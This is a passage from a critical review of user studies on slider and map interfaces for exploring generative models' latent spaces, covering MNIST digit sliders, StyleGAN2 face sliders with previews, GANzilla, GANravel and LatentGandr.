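They also compared each participant's performance on early and late targets. Average performance was always better in the second half with the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, but often worse with the autoencoders, perhaps because people gave up. People should improve if they are learning what the sliders do, but on MNIST some of the improvement could have come from discovering the digit buttons partway through. The practice questions didn't have these buttons, and several MTurk workers never realised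 they could use them.

As with the shapes and curves, the main rival explanation is that people search more or less blindly with every model, and some models have fewer outputs to search through. The reconstruction errors give this some support, since they suggest that the autoencoder can produce a wider variety of digits than the β-TCVAE. Ross and colleagues reply that people did much better with the semi-supervised model than with the β-TCVAE, even though its lower reconstruction error (20.8 against 25.4) suggests a larger search space.

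This comparison is weaker than it sounds. The semi-supervised model's completion rate is only 0.11 higher than the β-TCVAE's. With 15 people in each group and the spread Ross and colleagues report, a standard *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.24. The difference in rated difficulty is more convincing, but its *p*-value of about 0.005 is still well above their significance threshold.

Rebuilding error cannot rule out one version of the rival explanation. A model could have a higher completion rate because its controls are easier to search blindly, even if nobody understood them. Models A and B draw exactly the same rectangles, so their search spaces are the same size. Someone who only watches the score gets stuck at 75% with model B. With model A, the same person sets the width to 8, sees the score rise to 50%, sets the height to 2 and reaches 100%. Disentangled sliders make blind search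 easier because the best position for one depends less on the others.

The best evidence against this comes from the students, who described using their knowledge of the semi-supervised model's sliders to decide what to move, but there were only ten of them. The MTurk study saved every worker's slider movements, and repeated loops through all the sliders would suggest that the worker was watching the score. Single moves are harder to interpret. *The Efficacy and Development of Students' Problem-Solving Strategies During Compulsory Schooling* describes changing one variable at a time as a systematic way to test hypotheses about a system, so someone carefully learning what a slider does might make the same movement as someone watching the score.

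### Excluded participants and the digit buttons

The completion rates include only MTurk workers who matched at least one of their seven targets. Ross and colleagues used this rule to remove people who had given up or had never noticed the digit buttons. Because of it, they needed 156 people to fill the 105 places. The rule kept 88% of participants for the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model (about 2 of 17 excluded) but only 42% for the ten-dimensional autoencoder (about 21 of 36 excluded).

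The exclusions make the autoencoder look better than it was. Everyone excluded had a completion rate of zero. Counting them would lower the ten-dimensional autoencoder's rate from 0.35 to about 0.15, and the semi-supervised model's from 0.71 to about 0.63. The gap would widen, so the exclusions did not create the main result.

Excluding participants who matched no targets makes other comparisons unreliable. The 15 people who remained in the ten-dimensional autoencoder group matched a median of one target, the minimum for inclusion, so at least eight of them matched exactly one, while the rest averaged four or more. These 15 were probably more persistent or more skilled than the typical recruit. That could explain why the autoencoder's difficulty rating fell slightly when the number of sliders doubled, since many of the people who struggled most had been excluded.

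Adding the excluded people back would not fully solve the problem, because a score of zero could come from someone who tried hard and failed or from someone who wanted to finish quickly. Workers received $3.75 for completing the study, and they could skip all seven targets after a little over five minutes of moving sliders.

The semi-supervised model's lead is also hard to interpret because Ross and colleagues had used labels to train one of its controls to choose the digit. All ten students mentioned being able to choose the number when they explained why this model was easier. Eight of them also found its sliders at least partly understandable, so the digit control may not account for the whole difference. But the study had no condition in which the program set the correct digit in advance and users adjusted only the style, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from clearer sliders.

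Comparing the β-TCVAE with the autoencoder is the fairer test of learning without labels. The β-TCVAE had a higher completion rate (0.62 against 0.38), but a *t*-test on the reported averages and spreads gives a *p*-value of about 0.01, far above the study's threshold for significance. InfoGAN, which also had buttons and learned without labels, reached only 0.51, so buttons alone were not enough.

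### When the match score and the eye disagree

Eight of the ten students complained that the match score did not reflect how similar the images looked. They usually felt that the digits matched by the time they reached 75%, but before that, changes in the score seemed to have little to do with real progress.

The problem arises partly because handwriting is made of thin lines. If a vertical stroke four pixels wide moves one pixel sideways, the old and new strokes share three of the five columns they cover, so their agreement is 60%, although they look almost identical. After a move of two pixels it is 33%, and after four pixels it is zero. A digit with the right shape in slightly the wrong place can therefore score worse than a different digit that overlaps the target more.

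Someone who understands the sliders can ignore the score for a while and work by eye, but someone who doesn't has only the score to follow. A score that reflects human perception poorly may therefore widen the gap between models people understand and models they don't. It can also count a good visual match as a failure. Ross and colleagues suggested replacing the score with a measure designed to reflect human perception, provided it could run fast enough in a web browser.

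Better measures have since appeared, but they do not remove the problem. In *JLD* (2026), a new measure of image distance agreed with people about which of two distorted photographs was closer to the original in 90% of cases, the highest rate among 17 measures tested. That task is easier than judging a half-finished attempt at a digit. In *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) warn that when people try to recreate an image, an unsuitable score may encourage changes that improve the score but make the match look worse. Li and colleagues also found a case in which the slider-made image that looked closer to its target was further away by their measure.

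## Face images and the cost of each extra slider

Unlike Ross and colleagues, who varied the model, Dang and colleagues varied the sliders. Slider panels had become the usual way to try out a generative model, but nobody had studied how the panel affected what people did. Published tools offered from 5 to 80 dimensions, with no guidance on how many a person could handle.

The model was StyleGAN2, trained on photographs of faces. Each slider moved the code along one principal component, starting with the first component at the top. Participants worked with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders, using plain sliders once and "filmstrip" sliders once for each number, so each person had 14 targets. Dang and colleagues recruited 156 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They kept 138 after removing incomplete or invalid attempts, such as those of people who never moved a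 slider.

A filmstrip slider has five small previews along its range of −5 to 5. Each shows what the current face would look like with the slider at that point. If the user turns the hair blond with one slider, the program redraws the previews on all the others with blond hair. Giving each slider a fixed sample, such as a row of hair colours, would be simpler, but it would work only if somebody already knew what the slider does and it did the same to every face.

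Researchers in human-computer interaction call this kind of information feedforward, because users see the result of an action before they complete it. *Feedforward in Generative AI* (2025) applies the idea to chatbots. While the user types a prompt, the interface shows a topic phrase and an outline of the likely answer, and the user can edit both.

### Making a target from slider offsets

For each task, the program picked a random face with code *w*₀ and set all the sliders to zero. It then drew a random offset for every slider and shifted the code by those amounts:

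*w*(target) = *w*₀ + *t*₁*v*₁ + *t*₂*v*₂ + … + *t*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is the direction of the first slider and *t*₁ its offset. The user's face follows the same formula, with the current slider positions in place of the offsets, so setting every slider to its offset reproduces the target exactly. With one slider and an offset of −2.2, the user only has to move that slider from the centre to −2.2. Even with ten sliders, the user cannot control 502 of the code's directions, but these cannot cause a mismatch because the starting face and the target are the same in all of them.

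Each participant saw the same seven faces with both kinds of slider. The second time a face appeared, it had new offsets and a different number of sliders, so remembering the earlier solution did not help.

Dang and colleagues showed no match score so that users would focus on the sliders. They also set no time limit or pass mark. Users compared the two faces by eye and pressed "done" or "skip".

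Letting users judge when a face matches avoids the problem with the digit score, which often didn't match what people saw, but it makes success subjective. People seem to have used the "done" and skip buttons sensibly. Skipped faces were 1.7 standard deviations less similar to their targets than accepted ones, as measured by a face recognition model. The share of tasks marked "done" still isn't comparable with the completion rates for shapes, curves and digits, where success meant getting within a fixed distance of the target.

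### Interactions, switches and overshoots

Dang and colleagues recorded every slider movement and counted three things. An interaction is one click or continuous drag, and a pause of up to 250 milliseconds doesn't end it. A switch is a change from one slider to another. An overshoot is a move that carries a slider past its target value. They left out skipped tasks and fitted each count with a regression model, which in simplified form is

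log(expected count) = *a* + *bN* + *cF* + *dNF*

*N* is the number of sliders, and *F* is 1 for filmstrips and 0 for plain sliders. The model also included a separate baseline for each participant, since some people adjust the controls more than others.

| Count | *b* (each added slider) | *c* (filmstrips) | *d* (filmstrips, per slider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Switches | 0.24 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
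| Overshoots | 0.17 | −0.33 | −0.11 |

Because the model works with logarithms, each added slider multiplies the expected count by a fixed factor, which for plain sliders is *e* to the power *b*. Each added plain slider therefore raises the expected number of interactions by about 19% and switches by about 27%. For overshoots the paper reports 23%, but its coefficient of 0.17 gives about 19%.

With previews, the growth factor per slider is *e* to the power *b* + *d*. For interactions, *b* + *d* = 0.18 − 0.11 = 0.07, so each added slider increases the number of interactions by only about 7%.

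The overall benefit of previews is harder to determine. Dang and colleagues report that filmstrips reduced interactions by 17%, but this figure comes from the coefficient *c* alone, which describes the difference where *N* is zero. If *N* is the plain number of sliders, 17% is the reduction on a panel with no sliders. They probably didn't measure *N* from its average of about 4.7, because the positive *c* for switches would then mean that previews led to more switches at an average number of sliders, whereas people generally switched less with previews. With *N* counted from zero, the model's estimate is 25% fewer interactions with one slider, 52% with five and 72% with ten.

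These savings did not clearly improve speed or accuracy. Each added slider lengthened a task by about 22.5 seconds, and previews did not significantly change the time. Previews also had no significant overall effect on accuracy, whether measured by the final slider positions or by the face recognition model. However, with plain sliders, each added slider increased the distance from the correct positions by 2.79 units, and previews reduced this increase slightly, by 0.20. The face recognition measure did not confirm this improvement.

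Dang and colleagues report that previews had no significant overall effect on time or accuracy, but they don't estimate the size of either effect, so a modest benefit remains possible. The previews were slow. Ten filmstrips need 50 new images after every move, and a full update took between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds, depending on the number of sliders. A user who waited 2.5 seconds after each of 20 moves would spend 50 seconds waiting. Faster hardware might have produced a different result for time.

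Accuracy fell as sliders were added, partly because of how the program made the targets. A face with ten random offsets usually starts further from its target than a face with one, so even someone who never touched the sliders would end up further away in the ten-slider task.

### Constant percentages and constant amounts

Dang and colleagues describe the growth in interactions with plain sliders as linear, which would mean that each extra slider adds a roughly constant number of interactions. But in their regression model, interactions increase by 19% per slider. This is compound growth, so each slider adds more interactions than the one before.

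The table assumes that a task with one slider takes ten interactions. It compares the two readings, using the fitted coefficients for compound growth and two extra interactions per added slider for linear growth. The last column also starts from ten, so it shows only how fast the count grows with previews.

| Sliders | Plain, compound | Plain, linear | With previews, compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
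| 2 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| 8 | 35 | 24 | 16 |
| 10 | 51 | 28 | 19 |

The two readings for plain sliders are almost the same up to five sliders, but at ten, one is nearly double the other. A steeper straight line, adding about 4.5 interactions per slider, would also rise from 10 interactions at one slider to 51 at ten, but it would give 28 at five sliders instead of 21.

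The description of growth as "linear" is based on the average counts in a chart, while the constant percentage increase comes from a type of regression that can only produce compound growth. Dang and colleagues do not report a test of one against the other. The choice matters most for larger panels, for which there is no evidence. At 20 sliders, compound growth would give about 300 interactions and linear growth would give 48.

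The printed confidence interval for the interaction coefficient runs from 0.18 to 0.18, but this does not show whether the curve has the right shape. The interval is probably also too narrow, because the regression assumes a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of a count equals its average, and the number of times one person moves a slider may well vary more than that from face to face.

Effort has to grow with the number of sliders, because each slider has its own offset and even someone who understood them all perfectly would need one move for each. Dang and colleagues compare users' effort with the number of possible faces, which grows much faster. With five settings per slider, one slider gives 5 faces and ten sliders give 9,765,625. Users clearly did not search all of these, but anyone who adjusts one slider at a time avoids having to, whether or not they understand what the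 sliders do.

With previews, the average number of interactions stopped rising at around three or four sliders, a pattern Dang and colleagues call logarithmic. The 7% figure doesn't reflect this levelling off, because compound growth at any positive rate gets steeper. The flat count also means that users made about as many moves in total with ten sliders as with four. They may have set each slider more efficiently or left some alone, but the counts are not enough to tell which.

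### The order in which people moved the sliders

The movement logs show a difference in method that does not appear in the times or accuracy scores. With plain sliders, people usually started at the top and worked down the panel in order, sometimes going back up by one. With filmstrips, they also tended to start at the top, but the order after that varied much more. Dang and colleagues conclude that people used the previews to decide which slider to move next.

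Users may have worked from the top down partly because they were used to reading lists that way. It was also a reasonable plan on this panel, because the top slider controlled the component with the greatest spread, so users dealt with large changes before small ones. Randomizing the slider order would separate the two explanations.

Early in a task, people with plain sliders moved further from the target on average. In individual logs, they appeared to be making more or less random moves to find out what each slider did. If the correct setting is −2.2 and the user tries +3, the distance for that slider rises from 2.2 to 5.2, but the user has learned something about what it does. People did not show this early drift with filmstrips, where the previews gave them much of the same information before they moved a slider.

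Error AUC adds up a user's error throughout the task, so it penalises exploring, even when exploring is how the user comes to understand the model. Two interfaces to the same model could get different error totals simply because one makes trial moves unnecessary.

Slow previews are another possible explanation for part of the reduction in interactions. The program greyed out each slider while its images were loading. The sliders still worked, but users may have waited and so made fewer moves. Updates took longer with more sliders, and the reduction in interactions also grew with the number of sliders. The delay less easily explains why people jumped between sliders in a more varied order or why they stopped drifting away from the target at the start, so the previews probably did change how people searched.

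The slider design also changed which faces people saw on the way to the target, so someone examining a model for odd or biased outputs could see different examples with different designs. Dang and colleagues add that people may take a preview in the middle of a slider as the "normal" face, since earlier research found that people treat the visual midpoint of a scale as its typical value.

### Knowing how to use a slider

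Dang and colleagues conclude that previews mainly gave people interaction knowledge, meaning that they learned to use the sliders effectively but couldn't necessarily explain them. The term comes from *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* by Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), which presents a framework based on a review of 222 papers. They define interaction knowledge as knowing how to do something in a system, and distinguish it from output knowledge, which concerns one particular result, and process knowledge, which concerns how the underlying model works. For example, a user might know that pulling the third slider to the left brings this face closer to the target without being able to name what the slider changes or predict what it would do to another face.

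The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. Fewer overshoots and a more varied order of moves suggest that people could predict what the sliders would do. After each task, however, they rated the sliders' interpretability about the same with and without previews. In the final questionnaire, 35% of the 78 people who suggested improvements asked for labels on the sliders. The study did not require anyone to explain what a slider did, so it did not directly test whether they could.

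Previews may even make interaction knowledge unnecessary. A user can find the small face that most resembles the target and move the slider to that point, without remembering anything for the next task. Users who work this way would not have that knowledge if the previews were removed.

The study's design could show whether the previews taught people about the directions. Half the participants used filmstrips first and then plain sliders, and the top slider controlled the same principal component in every task. If the previews taught them, this half should have done better with plain sliders than the half who started with plain sliders. The published regressions include the number and type of sliders but not the order in which people used the two types. Dang and colleagues released the interaction data, so other researchers could test for this effect.

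Many participants still liked the filmstrip previews. Of the 51 people who commented on the interpretability of the two designs, 37% said they preferred filmstrips and 8% preferred plain sliders. One person who preferred plain sliders found it easier to concentrate on the two main faces without a distracting row of small ones. These comments were optional, but everyone rated their workload after each task, and previews had no significant effect on any part of those ratings, including mental demand, effort and frustration.

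### The advice to show three to five sliders

Ross and colleagues expected people to find a model overwhelming if it had "many tens or hundreds" of dimensions. Dang and colleagues found that difficulties began at around five to ten dimensions, and they recommend that applications for the general public show at most three to five sliders at a time.

The recommended limit of five sliders is a judgement about how much difficulty an application's users should have to put up with, and a designer with more patient users could reasonably choose a higher number. The study found no threshold at five. Difficulty rose steadily with the number of sliders, and no tasks used six, seven or nine. Each added slider multiplied the odds of a better interpretability rating by 0.66, so with five sliders the odds had already fallen to about a fifth of their level with one, but most people still marked the harder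 tasks as done.

The order of the tasks makes it uncertain how much difficulty each slider adds. Everyone worked from one slider up to ten with the first design, then did the same with the second. Dang and colleagues chose this order because a pilot study had shown that tasks with many sliders could be very hard, and they point out that any practice would have helped people with the later tasks. If so, each slider adds more difficulty than they estimated. But the ten-slider tasks also came at the end of each set, in a session that lasted 45 minutes on average, so any tiredness or boredom would have made those tasks look harder than they were. A random order would have spread both effects evenly across the tasks.

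The added sliders were not all alike. The tenth slider controlled the tenth principal component, along which the codes vary less than along the first nine, so its effect may be subtler or harder to describe. In a 2026 pilot study by Li and colleagues with eight filmstrip sliders, a few participants found the sliders towards the bottom of the panel less interpretable. The drop in ratings could therefore come from more sliders, worse sliders, or both. Comparing five high-ranked directions with five low-ranked ones would help separate these explanations, because the number of sliders would stay the same.

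The preview delays matter less for this recommendation than the use of a single model, since adding sliders also made the task harder when the sliders were plain. Ross and colleagues had found that doubling the dimensions of the semi-supervised digit model barely changed its completion rate, although some of its sliders had no visible effect. Dang and colleagues accept that clearer dimensions would probably make extra sliders easier to use, and describe their advice as conservative. They deliberately used the PCA directions without picking out or labelling the good ones, because researchers often have to work with a model in that state. Their advice may not apply to a photo editor with ten sliders labelled "smile", "age" and so on.

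*A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026), which compares 51 systems, notes that equal steps on these sliders produce equal steps in the model's code, but not necessarily equal changes in the picture. A face might hardly change over half the range and then change abruptly, so users would be more likely to overshoot. The proposed remedy is to stretch and compress the scale until equal movements produce roughly equal visible changes. The same problem affects newer sliders for diffusion models, which adjust the model's weights instead of a latent code. If uneven steps caused some of the difficulty with faces, rescaling could make a larger panel of sliders manageable without changing the model or its directions.

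Limiting researchers to five sliders leaves much of a model like StyleGAN2 unexplored. Dang and colleagues suggest letting researchers hide sliders that aren't currently useful, merge related ones and change their order. Ross and colleagues similarly suggest testing groups of dimensions separately, but they doubt that this would work for every model. Because working memory is limited, they think a code with 100 dimensions may be impossible to understand unless only a few dimensions matter at any one time.

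## Local maps and directions defined by users

Later tools replaced the fixed panel of PCA sliders. GANzilla and GANravel let users find or repair directions themselves, while LatentGandr has users pick a region of the latent space on a map, then gives them controls computed for that region alone.

### Finding a direction with GANzilla

Evirgen and Chen (2022), in *GANzilla*, describe a tool for finding a direction that makes a change the user has in mind, such as a particular kind of smile. It works on StyleGAN2's style parameters, which set the strength of individual filters inside the generator and are less entangled than the latent code. A search goes like this:

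1. The user can brush over an area, such as the mouth, on a few sample faces. The program then keeps only the parameters whose filters matter most in that area.
2. The program creates a large number of random directions. Each one raises or lowers a small random subset of the parameters.
3. It applies every direction to a face, groups the resulting pictures by their content and shows one thumbnail per group, with six groups by default.
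4. The user selects the promising groups ("gather") and asks for new ones based on them ("scatter"). To scatter, the program averages random pairs of the selected directions, adds some random variation and groups the results again.
5. The user tries a direction on other faces, with a slider for its strength, and saves it if it works.

Scattering can combine features. One participant wanted to change both the eyes and the mouth, found them in separate groups, and scattered the two groups together.

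Twelve people, most with an engineering background, used the tool for three matching tasks each. In each task, they saw several faces before and after the same edit and had to find one direction that reproduced the edit on all of them. In the earlier experiments, a user only had to match one output. The edits were made using directions, so an exact answer existed, but a random search was very unlikely to find it.

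Tasks took a little over seven minutes on average. To score the results, Evirgen and Chen applied 1,000 random directions to the same faces and used a face recognition model to rank all the images, including the participants', by similarity to the target. In 33 of the 36 tasks, the participant's image ranked in the top five.

### What a comparison with random edits can show

A random direction would rank in the top five about 0.5% of the time, so the participants weren't picking directions at random. But they looked through many thumbnails and tested between six and seven directions per task. Someone who could always recognise the best of 100 random edits would reach the top five about 38% of the time. With 650 edits, the figure would be 92%, which is the participants' own success rate. Browsing a large enough collection could therefore explain much of the result without scattering. Participants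 scattered fewer than two times per task on average, and four of the twelve did about half of all the scattering.

The participants had other advantages over the random edits. Brushing over the mouth removes many directions that would have changed the wrong part of the face. Participants also adjusted the strength of the directions they tested, and some of the random directions might have scored better at a different strength. A harder test would use the same brushed area for the random edits and the best strength for each direction.

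A high rank also doesn't mean a close match, because all 1,000 random edits could be poor. The similarity scores give a better idea of this:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited face and target | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Participant's edit and target | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

If a score of 1 is a perfect match, participants closed about 9%, 23% and 27% of the gap. These percentages may understate how well participants did, since a face recognition model is built to identify people and may respond oddly to changes of expression. Still, they are consistent with one participant's remark that the main change, a bigger smile, was easy to find but the secondary changes were hard.

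The same people also edited faces to match the words "old", "happy" and "surprised". CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scored their edits as closer to the words than the ten best random edits. A different program had chosen those ten, so CLIP might have scored other random edits higher. People also found visibly different directions for the same word, so a single slider labelled "happy" would have suited only some of them.

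None of these comparisons show whether GANzilla is better than a panel of PCA sliders. Evirgen and Chen regard the tool as a complement to automatic methods and did not compare the two.

The best evidence that people understood their directions is how they tested them. Seven of the twelve participants heavily used negative strengths, which run a direction backwards, and several said this helped them check or understand what the direction did. One participant who could find only the opposite of the required change used it in reverse.

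### Repairing a direction with GANravel

GANzilla's directions were often entangled. One participant noticed that making a face happier also changed its skin tone. In *GANravel*, Evirgen and Chen (2023) turned to repairing such directions.

The user starts by choosing some faces with the wanted feature, say glasses, and perhaps some without. The program averages the parameters of each group and takes the difference:

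*d* = Σ*a*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ*a*ᵢ − Σ*b*ⱼ*u*ⱼ / Σ*b*ⱼ

Here *s*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are the parameters and weight of a face with glasses, and *u*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are those of a face without. Every weight starts at 1. If the user picks only faces with glasses, the program subtracts the average of 10,000 random faces instead.

Suppose the people with glasses are 60, 60 and 30 years old, and those without are 40 on average. The first group's average age is 50, so the direction will tend to add ten years along with the glasses. Raising the 30-year-old's weight from 1 to 4 lowers the group's average to 40, which removes the age difference. This works to the extent that age varies linearly with the parameters.

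Weights suit features that affect the whole face, such as age or gender. For smaller areas, the user paints a mask on a test image. "Preserve" strengthens the direction's effect on the filters that matter most in the masked area, and "discard" weakens it. If a direction for glasses also closes the mouth, the user could preserve the area around the eyes and discard the mouth.

Sixteen people who had never worked with GANs used the tool to edit faces, with goals such as adding glasses but no target image to match. Evirgen and Chen compared the directions for glasses, smiling and age with those from GANzilla and three automatic methods: GANSpace, InterFaceGAN (which uses trained classifiers to find directions) and StyleFlow. They judged how well each direction preserved the person's identity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used a classifier for 40 facial attributes to count wanted and unwanted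 changes.

| Method | Identity, glasses | Identity, smile | Identity, age | Wanted attribute appeared | Attributes lost | New attributes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 72% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| GANSpace | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 70% | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| StyleFlow | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 69% | 12.0% | 13.9% |
| GANzilla | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 67% | 12.1% | 10.3% |
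| GANravel | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 75% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

The success rates did not differ significantly, so GANravel's advantage was that it changed other features less. Identity scores alone would not show this, because a direction that did nothing would score 1. The GANzilla row is less informative than the others because no participants used GANzilla in this study, and the researchers found its directions themselves.

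The participants' own progress is stronger evidence, because each direction is compared with its own earlier version. Between the first and last versions, the share of attributes lost fell by roughly 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the goal, while the success rate barely changed.

In a second study, 16 other people made humorous pictures of dogs with another GAN. On a measure of how well an edit preserved the dog's breed, GANravel's directions scored 0.91 and GANzilla's scored 0.45. When participants used GANravel to repair their GANzilla directions, the score rose to 0.90. The problem with identity scores is more serious here because people chose their own edits, so no classifier could check that the intended change was still there after the repair.

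GANravel's users also seem to have learned something about the model. After three tasks, their first attempts at a direction were 41% less entangled than before, and they spent longer choosing the initial faces. One participant had trouble finding men with curly hair, so they used mostly women, some with curls and some without, which kept gender out of the direction. This required knowing which features the model tended to combine.

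Some directions worked on certain test faces and failed on others. Participants couldn't tell whether the direction was still entangled or the model was unable to make that change to that face. Some attributed the failures to the model and accepted partial success. Others kept working and found that a less entangled direction worked on more faces.

### Why a straight axis can fit badly

A direction can also fail on some faces because the latent space is curved. Global PCA, which is fitted to codes from the whole latent space, gives each slider one straight direction, and every starting image moves parallel to it. Little, Jung and Maggioni (2009), in *Multiscale Estimation of Intrinsic Dimensionality of Data Sets*, illustrate the problem with points on a circle. The angle alone locates any point, but PCA needs two directions, and neither follows the circle. A curve that keeps bending into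 new dimensions can need as many PCA directions as the space has dimensions.

The straight line approximates the curve well over short distances. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 along the tangent ends only 0.005 away from the circle, but a step of 1 ends 0.41 away. Codes off the curve are unlike those the generator was trained on, so the image may degrade.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, looked for this kind of curvature in StyleGAN2's space of *w* codes. At many codes, they calculated the directions in which nearby codes spread most, which amounts to running PCA on a tiny neighbourhood. These directions were similar at codes close together and much less similar at codes far apart, though still more alike than expected by chance. Global PCA directions worked well for small movements. When the researchers moved faces a long way, image quality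 fell sharply along the global directions but much less along the local ones.

Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, found evidence on the other side. They measured how fast the image changes along each direction from different starting points. The rates at two random *w* codes had an average correlation of 0.87 to 0.89, so a direction that changes one image a lot usually changes others a lot too. The two results are compatible, because a direction could have a strong effect everywhere and still add a beard to one face and change the lighting on another. The correlation also covers directions whose effects differ by many orders of magnitude, so it could stay high even if the few strongest directions varied from place to place.

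Curvature also depends on the layer. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) reports that global directions gave better images in less distorted layers. Moving the sliders to a less distorted layer is therefore an alternative to making them local.

### Building the map in LatentGandr

LatentGandr, which Li and colleagues published in April 2026, divides the latent space into neighbourhoods and runs PCA separately in each. This requires knowing how large a neighbourhood can be while staying roughly flat, and how many directions it needs. Li and colleagues estimate both with multiscale singular value decomposition, a method from Little and colleagues.

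The program draws a ball around a code and measures how far the codes inside it spread along each of their principal directions. It repeats this with larger balls and averages these spreads, called singular values, over many centres. Spread along a real dimension of the data grows in proportion to the ball's radius, spread caused by curvature grows with the square of the radius, and spread from random noise stays about the same. The estimated local dimension is the number of directions in which spread grows in proportion to the radius.

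Little and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 noisy points from a nine-dimensional sphere placed in a space of 100 dimensions. In the smallest balls, noise hid the structure. In larger ones, nine singular values stood out from the rest, and a tenth rose slowly because of the sphere's curvature. The radius therefore has to be large enough to overcome the noise but small enough to limit the effect of curvature. Each ball must also contain enough points, but according to *Multiscale Geometric Methods for Data Sets I* (2012), the number required grows only in proportion to the local dimension.

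For a StyleGAN2 model of wild animals, Li and colleagues estimated five dimensions and saw no significant curvature. This supports treating each neighbourhood as flat, but it gives little evidence that curvature made global PCA fit these animals badly. Local PCA could fit better simply because different animals vary in different ways. If lions differ from one another mainly in their manes and foxes mainly in their colouring, each group needs its own axes even in a flat space.

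To build the map, the program picks a random code and draws a ball of the chosen radius around it. It repeats this with codes outside the existing balls until every code is covered. Neighbourhoods that share codes attract each other in the layout, and each appears as a thumbnail of its average animal. Clicking on a thumbnail opens a set of image grids. The first grid varies the first principal component from left to right and the second from top to bottom, the next grid pairs the third and fourth, and so on.

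A grid shows two directions changing together, which a latent traversal cannot show. But the four grids cover only four of the 28 pairs that eight directions form, so a user would not see, for example, how the first direction interacts with the third.

### Geometric accuracy and human accuracy

Li and colleagues conclude that LatentGandr outperforms methods based on global PCA. They base this on the distance between each code and its projection, the nearest point that a given set of directions can reach. These distances were smaller with local PCA than with global PCA.

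With the same number of directions, local PCA is almost guaranteed to fit a neighbourhood better than global PCA, because PCA finds the flat surface that best fits the points it receives, and a surface fitted to all the data cannot do better on one neighbourhood. It is more informative that six local directions fitted better than eight global ones, though this comparison leaves out the user's first step, which is to choose the right neighbourhood.

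They also found that local PCA gave the smallest distances between neighbouring points. That is weaker evidence, because a method that squeezed all the points together would also do well. A better check would compare each distance with its original value.

Li and colleagues also argue that staying within a neighbourhood reduces the risk of unrealistic images. Choi and colleagues' results make this plausible, but a good fit does not prove it, because data can lie close to a flat surface without covering all of it (*Manifold Hypothesis*, 2026). A grid might therefore include images from an empty part of the surface, where the generator has had little training.

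The pilot study tested whether the better fit helped people. Fifteen university students tried to reproduce six animal pictures with LatentGandr and six with the filmstrip sliders from Dang and colleagues' study. Both interfaces had eight dimensions. All participants had the same six targets, in random order, and saw no match score. They had half an hour of training and no time limit.

Users reached comparable accuracy with LatentGandr but needed more interactions and more time, so its geometric advantage did not improve their performance on this task. The pilot cannot show whether the local directions caused this, because the display also changed, from sliders to a map with grids. Li and colleagues had also built a version with filmstrip sliders for the local directions. Comparing that version with the global sliders would have isolated the effect of local PCA.

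### Targets that eight controls cannot reach

Dang and colleagues used only reachable targets, whereas Li and colleagues sampled their target animals at random. A random animal differs from the starting image in all 512 dimensions of its code, and eight sliders can change the code in only eight directions, so users almost certainly could not reach the targets with the global sliders. They almost certainly could not reach them with LatentGandr either, unless a target lay exactly on the flat surface of some neighbourhood.

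An unreachable target limits everyone's score. Suppose a code has three numbers, sliders control only the first two, and the user starts at (0, 0, 0) with a target of (3, 4, 12). Someone who understands both sliders perfectly moves to (3, 4, 0) and ends 12 away, while someone who never touches them stays 13 away. If the target were (3, 4, 0), which is reachable, their distances would be 0 and 5. The unreachable part makes a large difference in skill look small, so the "comparable accuracy" in the pilot could hide a real difference between the interfaces in either direction.

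It also makes failures and extra interactions harder to interpret. A user who gives up may have found the best setting and correctly seen that the stripes were still wrong, while a careful user may keep searching for a match that the controls cannot produce.

The distance from a target to its projection is the smallest error any user could achieve with those directions. In the geometric results, this minimum was generally lower for local PCA, yet people ended up about equally far from the targets with both interfaces. If the six animals were typical, this suggests that LatentGandr's users left more avoidable error. They may have picked the wrong neighbourhood, or the grids may have been too coarse for final adjustments.

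Making the targets reachable without biasing the comparison would not be simple. Targets made by shifting an image along the global directions would favour the sliders, and targets made by shifting it along local directions would favour LatentGandr. Random targets avoid that bias. The study could have kept them and reported how far each result was from the best result that interface could produce.

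### Maps to start and sliders to finish

The students' comments showed a clearer difference between the two interfaces than their scores did. They generally found LatentGandr easier to get started with, because the map gave them an overview and a starting point that already resembled the target, but they found the sliders more intuitive for fine adjustments. Recorded attempts fit these comments. In one example, a slider user needed several moves to get to roughly the right kind of animal, while a LatentGandr user picked a neighbourhood and began refining at once.

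Some participants suggested using a map for the first choice and sliders for the rest. However, some people found the map cluttered by the number of starting images, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that searching for the best neighbourhood can become tedious. Smaller neighbourhoods fit the data better, but there are more of them to search.

A program could avoid fixed neighbourhoods by recalculating the sliders around the user's current image. Choi and colleagues needed about 0.05 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer to find the local directions at one code. But each slider's effect would then change as the user moved. Even with LatentGandr's fixed neighbourhoods, the first direction for lions may not have the same effect as the first direction for foxes. Users may therefore have to relearn local controls in each neighbourhood, whereas they can carry what they learn about a global slider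 from one target to the next, even if it fits some images badly.

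## Searching by choosing among suggestions

The tools described so far let the user decide what to change, but another group of methods leaves that to an algorithm. The user picks the output closest to the target from a small set, and the algorithm uses that choice to select which latent codes to try next. The user may not know that the model has latent dimensions.

### One round of a search

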